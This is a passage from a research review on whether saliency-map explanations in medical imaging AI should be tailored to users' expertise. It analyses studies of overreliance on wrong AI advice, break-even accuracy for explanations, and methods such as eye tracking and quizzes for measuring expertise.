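Other evidence also suggests that expertise gives limited protection against wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which even experts followed incorrect advice, although participants knew the system was unreliable. Measuring only diagnoses can miss some of the harm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, when the AI's risk estimate was wrong, trainee radiologists chose the wrong treatment plan in 19.4% of the breast imaging cases they had categorised correctly.

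Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, varied separately whether the AI's answer was right and whether its explanation was. They gave 136 people a bird identification test and used the scores to class 83 as experts and 53 as non-experts. Each person then identified 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. Some saw a sentence about the bird's features, and others saw three similar photographs. The AI was right about half the birds. Half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones came with an explanation that didn't fit the species it had named.

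Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. When the AI was right and the person had initially been wrong, a correct explanation did more to persuade non-experts to switch than experts. Morrison and colleagues tested this difference between the groups directly and found it significant for photographs (p = .03) and borderline for sentences (p = .05).

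An explanation that fits a wrong answer can make the answer more convincing. Suppose the AI mistakes a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler. The error is easy to miss if the AI shows three photographs of orange-crowned warblers, but a careful user may notice the mismatch if it shows three of Tennessee warblers. The estimates for the photograph group suggest that people resisted wrong answers less often when the photographs fitted those answers, although the paper's text reports the opposite.

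The published accuracies imply that non-experts identified only 46 of 636 birds correctly without help, or about 7%. That leaves very few correct answers from which to judge how well they resist bad advice. With the AI they reached 43–46%, close to the 50% they would have scored by copying it every time. Experts rose from about 47% alone to 56% with the AI, which was also better than the AI's own 50%.

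Bad explanations may also do lasting harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a later experiment in which people classified architectural styles. Incorrect written explanations made them worse at the task, even after they stopped using the AI. A misleading map could therefore affect a trainee doctor's future patients as well as the current one.

These comparisons are evidence that skill reduces overreliance. They are weaker evidence that skill changes how people respond to a misleading saliency map, because only the 2025 radiographer experiment tested such maps on both more and less experienced people. Skill probably protects people mainly when they can reach a confident answer on their own, which could explain why the expert radiographers rarely changed their minds about ordinary X-rays while experienced geneticists were often swayed on rare syndromes.

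### How accurate does the AI need to be?

A map that sometimes misleads people can still be worth having if the AI is right often enough. Suppose that adding a map to the AI's verdict raises doctors' accuracy by 6 points when the verdict is right and lowers it by 15 points when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the map breaks even when:

$$6p - 15(1-p) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{15}{6+15} \approx 0.71$$

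With these invented numbers, the map helps on average if the AI is right more than about 71% of the time. It adds 3.9 points when the AI is right 90% of the time and subtracts 2.4 points when the AI is right 60% of the time.

Different readers would have different break-even points:

| Reader | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who is easily misled | 6 | 25 | 81% |
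| Expert who is rarely misled | 6 | 5 | 45% |
| Expert who ignores most maps | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| Beginner who would usually be wrong anyway | 6 | 3 | 33% |

The spine classifier that Pe and colleagues tested was right about 77% of the time. At that rate, the easily misled novice would lose about 1.1 points by using the map, and the rarely misled expert would gain about 3.5. A hospital could then reasonably show the map only to the expert. But resisting bad advice doesn't lower the expert's break-even point if the expert ignores good advice just as often. Complete beginners might have the lowest break-even point, because wrong advice can only hurt someone who would otherwise have been right.

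The same formula gives rough break-even points for two of the experiments:

| Experiment and group | What the participants received | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues (2025), students | Verdict and heatmap | 42% |
| Rainey and colleagues (2025), qualified | Verdict and heatmap | 23% |
| Rainey and colleagues (2025), students | Heatmap only | None, since accuracy fell either way |
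| Rainey and colleagues (2025), qualified | Heatmap only | 60% |
| Sümer and colleagues, geneticists | AI's probabilities | 53% |
| Sümer and colleagues, geneticists | Probabilities and maps | 58% |

These figures are uncertain because the gains and losses used to calculate them are uncertain. All of them compare assistance with no assistance, so none isolates the effect of adding a map to a verdict. They also give every mistake equal weight, although a missed fracture may be much worse than an unnecessary scan.

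The calculation also assumes that the map is equally good whenever the verdict is right. If the map adds 6 points in the 70% of those cases where it marks the correct spot, but subtracts 2 points in the other 30%, the average gain falls to 3.6 points and the break-even accuracy rises from 71% to 81%. A hospital would therefore need to check the maps as well as the verdicts, preferably on its own patients. The AI in the 2025 radiographer experiment had done well in the laboratory but misjudged nine of 21 sets of X-rays from a real hospital.

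## Can a system measure expertise and choose the map to match?

Famiglini and colleagues suggested that future software could adapt its maps to the doctor's expertise, the model's prediction and the difficulty of the case, but they didn't build or test such a system.

To adapt to expertise, the software would need a way to measure it and a known best map for each level. The benefit of correctly matched maps would also have to outweigh the harm from maps chosen when the software misjudged someone. In the spine experiment, fine maps and traditional colours scored higher in both experience groups, so it doesn't identify a different best map for each level.

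Adapting to the model's prediction looks more promising, because the software already has the prediction. Fine maps did better when the AI predicted a fracture. Coarse maps did 5.9 points better when it didn't, though that difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real and half of all X-rays fall into each group, switching to coarse maps for the predicted healthy spines would add about 3 points to overall accuracy.

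Case difficulty is less useful for choosing a map. The experiment measured it by the doctors' own ratings, which the software wouldn't have until a doctor had looked at the case. Coarse maps also had no clear advantage on the harder X-rays.

### Measuring expertise

A hospital already has every doctor's job title and years of practice on file, so these measures need no new data collection, but they are weak. In the study by Yu and colleagues, neither chest specialism nor years of practice reliably predicted who benefited from AI.

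A short test measures skill more directly, provided that people take it honestly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) used a validated online test of AI literacy to recruit data scientists for a study of explanation tools, and 400 people responded with high scores. Interviews showed that most of them knew less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. Self-ratings were no better, because almost everyone rated themselves highly. The researchers recruited again through university newsletters and trusted contacts, and checked each person's test score against an interview.

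Gaze is harder to fake, and software could record it while doctors work. *AutoSIGHT* (Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka, 2025) trained a neural network to distinguish experts from non-experts by their eye movements. Participants judged whether images of irises were normal or abnormal. The abnormal images included diseased eyes, patterned contact lenses and computer-generated irises. The experts had either a medical doctorate in ophthalmology or at least a year of research experience in iris recognition. After discarding poor recordings, the researchers had data from six experts and 53 non-experts, who had each judged 54 images.

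The network's input was the path of the gaze over 5 to 30 seconds, plus the number of fixations, their average length and the average distance between them. The researchers left out whether the answers were right, since a system in real use often wouldn't have that information. They trained each version of the network on four experts and four non-experts, then tested it on one new person from each group. These are the average results of 12 versions for each length of recording:

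| Length of recording | What it covered | Mean AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | First decision only | 0.751 | 0.237 |
| 10 seconds | First decision only | 0.780 | 0.194 |
| 15 seconds | Decision and spoken explanation | 0.734 | 0.226 |
| 20 seconds | Decision and spoken explanation | 0.798 | 0.219 |
| 30 seconds | Decision and spoken explanation | 0.831 | 0.180 |

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.831 corresponds to putting only about 75% of recordings in the right group, and 0.751 to about 68%. The large standard deviations suggest that for some pairs of people the network did no better than guessing. People took only 9.5 seconds on average to reach a first decision, so the best result relied partly on how they looked at the image while explaining their answer aloud.

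Some of the apparent mistakes may have been due to how people were labelled expert or non-expert. Experts judged 46 of the 54 images correctly on average and non-experts 38, but the best non-expert got 45 and the weakest expert 39. Dowling and colleagues point out that some non-experts performed like experts for long periods, so a system might have been right to give them an expert's map.

The evidence on eye movements makes it doubtful that the method will work in other fields, though Dowling and colleagues expect it to because none of its measurements are specific to irises. Their experts made more fixations than non-experts, and the fixations were closer together. But in the research that Gegenfurtner and colleagues pooled, experts' eyes made longer jumps, and in the 2025 melanoma experiment the more experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations. A network trained on irises could therefore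 mistake a skilled dermatologist for a beginner. Each new task would probably need its own training data, from people whose expertise the researchers had established in some other way.

In *Tell Me Without Telling Me*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to infer visualisation literacy, or skill in reading charts. They asked 235 people online to answer 27 questions about blurred charts. Clicking on a chart brought a small area into focus, so the clicks showed roughly where each person was looking. A model called Sal2Lit used the clicks to predict whether each person scored high or low on three measures. With clicks from a single bar chart, it was right 73% of the time for basic chart reading, 93% for critical thinking about misleading charts, and 90% for people's ratings of their own ability.

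The average of 86% is impressive for something that takes less than a minute, but it comes from only 20 test participants. The researchers also chose that bar chart because it gave the highest accuracy of the 27, which probably inflates the result. Predicting self-ratings also isn't much use for choosing a map, because people who read charts moderately well rated themselves slightly lower than people who read them rather badly.

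Sal2Lit would also be hard to use on patients' X-rays. Of its 24 measurements, 20 compare a person's clicks with the average clicks of other groups on the same chart, such as high scorers or people who answered wrongly. A hospital has no such averages for a new X-ray. It could collect them for a fixed set of old X-rays, but it would be simpler to mark doctors' answers on that set. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that people can look at the same places and still reach different answers.

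Measuring expertise by marking answers doesn't take long. Suppose skilled doctors get 85% of X-rays right and less skilled ones 70%, roughly the two groups' scores in the iris study. A quiz of 10 X-rays with a pass mark of eight would put about 72% of doctors in the right group, and a quiz of 20 with a pass mark of 16 would put about 80% there. At 9.5 seconds per image, the longer quiz would take just over three minutes, though X-rays may need more time. A quiz can't detect that a doctor has become tired since taking it. Dowling and colleagues propose eye tracking for this, among other uses.

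### Knowledge of AI as a rival explanation

A radiologist could get every X-ray in the quiz right and still know nothing about how classifiers fail. If AI expertise determines which map people need, a system that measured only domain expertise would sort users by the wrong kind of expertise. Müller found that only two of 68 studies examined AI expertise.

One of them, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), gave 18 machine-learning practitioners a bird classifier with deliberate faults. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, so the model had learned to look for cacti. Each practitioner had about an hour to investigate the model with saliency maps, written lists of the features it relied on, and other tools.

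People with experience of image models generally found more faults. Some people without that experience found one or none because they didn't know where to start. But three of the seven most experienced people also found one or none. They weren't interested in looking for faults in the model's features, so the tools didn't suit the way they worked.

Balayn and colleagues found no strong link between expertise and the type of explanation people used. Most of the highly experienced participants relied mainly on saliency maps, but at least partly because they already knew them and were wary of unfamiliar tools. Less experienced people switched more freely between maps and text. If habit explains the difference, a system that matched explanations to expertise would mostly give people what they were used to.

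AI expertise also didn't make up for a lack of domain knowledge. Participants who knew little about birds had trouble working out which features the saliency maps marked, so they turned to the written feature names.

The other study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen et al., 2021), used a simpler task, in which people saw a photograph with the AI's label and decided whether the label was right. The experiment can't quite show that AI experts gained no more from saliency maps than laypeople did, though Müller cites it for that finding. Only 11 AI researchers took part. Five saw Grad-CAM maps and six saw three similar training images. None worked without an explanation, so their gain can't be calculated.

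On photographs that nobody had altered to fool the AI, the researchers with Grad-CAM were right 67% of the time. Laypeople scored 74% with Grad-CAM and 73% with only the AI's confidence. Five researchers are too few to conclude that AI expertise made anyone worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

Familiarity with the subject seems to have mattered more. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurate laypeople would be on a realistic mix of photographs. For everyday objects, they would be right about 85% of the time with the AI's label and confidence, and up to 89% with a heatmap as well, compared with 81% for the AI alone. For dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the AI alone. Breeds are also harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

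The researchers also asked people before each photograph whether they knew the class, and this knowledge accounted for roughly 1 to 6 percentage points of accuracy. Asking a doctor "Do you know this type of fracture?" might therefore be a useful measure of domain expertise. The question is quick and is about the case in front of her rather than her whole career, but she might overrate herself, as the data scientists did.

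Naqvi and colleagues' main study gives the best support for the idea that people with different levels of AI expertise want different displays. They watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP, a tool that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. The model used passenger records to predict who survived the Titanic. Experts preferred dense tables and plots that let them compare many cases, and called the bar charts too simplistic. Novices preferred the bar charts and found the dense plots cluttered or confusing.

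However, novices then scored 80.9% on ten questions about the data and the model, and experts 74.2%. The gap is less than one question and could easily be chance (a t-test gives a p-value of about .35). Everyone had access to all the plots, so the study doesn't show whether either group would have done better with only its favourites. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores to how each group worked. Novices studied the plots closely and rechecked them, while experts skimmed and relied more on first impressions. Denser plots might not have made the experts check more carefully.

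These were plots of tabular data, and the oldest "expert" was 30, so the preferences may not carry over to doctors reading saliency maps. If both kinds of expertise matter, the system has to classify each user on both. If each measure is right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the system would classify only 56% of users correctly on both.

### How much matching could gain

Suppose the right map adds 5 points to a doctor's accuracy and the wrong map subtracts 5, compared with no map. If the software chooses correctly in a proportion *p* of cases, the average gain is:

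$$5p - 5(1-p) = 10p - 5$$

The formula also works for giving everyone the same map, if *p* is the proportion of doctors whom that map suits. A map that suits half of them gains nothing on average, and one that suits 70% gains 2 points. Matching compares with these alternatives as follows:

| Correct assignment | Average gain | Advantage over one map that suits 50% | Advantage over one map that suits 70% |
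|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 75% | +2.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 90% | +4.0 | +4.0 | +2.0 |

Matching is better than giving everyone the same map only if the software picks the right map for more doctors than the single map would suit. In a department where 80% of the doctors are experienced, giving everyone the experts' map would gain 3 points. A system with 75% accuracy, about what the iris network reached with its longest recordings, could not gain as much.

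The result also depends on how much a wrong map lowers accuracy. If a wrong map lowered doctors' accuracy by 10 points instead of 5, a system that chose the right map 60% of the time would leave them 1 point less accurate on average than if they had no map.

All these numbers assume that each group does worse with the other group's map, which isn't what happened in the spine experiment. Suppose half the doctors are experienced, and the software gives fine maps to those it classes as experienced and coarse maps to the rest. If we take the published differences of 6.9 and 1.3 points at face value, the gains over giving everyone coarse maps would be:

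| Policy | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching, 60% correct | +2.3 |
| Matching, 75% correct | +2.8 |
| Matching, 90% correct | +3.2 |
| Matching, 100% correct | +3.5 |
| Fine maps for everyone | +4.1 |

Even with a perfect classifier, matching maps to expertise would work slightly worse than giving everyone fine maps, because less experienced doctors would lose the small benefit they get from fine maps. The experiment is too weak to establish this ranking, but its results don't justify a hospital buying an eye tracker to measure expertise.

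### Letting doctors choose

A simpler option is a button that lets doctors switch between maps. As with automatic assignment, this would help only if doctors chose the right map more often than a good default would suit them. Their preferences may not be a reliable guide, since the written explanations that participants in Kayser and colleagues' study liked best also misled them more.

Many people might never press the button, so the choice of default would still matter a great deal. All of Balayn and colleagues' participants browsed the explanations already on the screen, but only half used a tool that let them query the model about particular features.

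Switching between maps does have advantages. Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Interactivity x Explainability* that explanations of image models are often static, which can make them hard to interpret. Participants in the bird study found it useful to compare explanations quickly, and a third of them suggested ways to make the tools more interactive. A surgeon who saw a coarse patch over two vertebrae could switch to the fine map to see whether it highlighted one more than the other.

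She could also keep switching until she found a map that fit what she already believed. One of Balayn and colleagues' participants decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour, then looked at more images only to confirm it. Having several kinds of explanation may also be distracting. Nguyen and colleagues gave each person only one kind, partly because they expected switching between kinds to make the task harder.

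Software can also offer extra help that experts are free to skip. *ViStruct* (2025) describes a system that breaks a question about a chart into steps and highlights the relevant part of the chart for each step. People who considered themselves highly skilled with charts rated the system well, but they saw the steps as teaching for novices and didn't feel they had to follow them all. A saliency map could work the same way, with a plain, fine-grained map as the default and labels or similar cases available on request, so the software wouldn't need to identify experts. But these were opinions about a chart-reading tool, and they don't show that optional help improves diagnosis.

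Dowling and colleagues suggest using their method to adapt teaching material to a student's performance. Chang and colleagues suggest using theirs to highlight a chart's axes when someone seems lost, though they warn that this could reduce people's control over what they see. Neither team tested an adaptive display. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to maps matched to their expertise, a free choice of maps, or one good default. It should also include a group that gets maps picked at random by the software, because otherwise a benefit of seeing varied maps could be mistaken for a benefit of matching.
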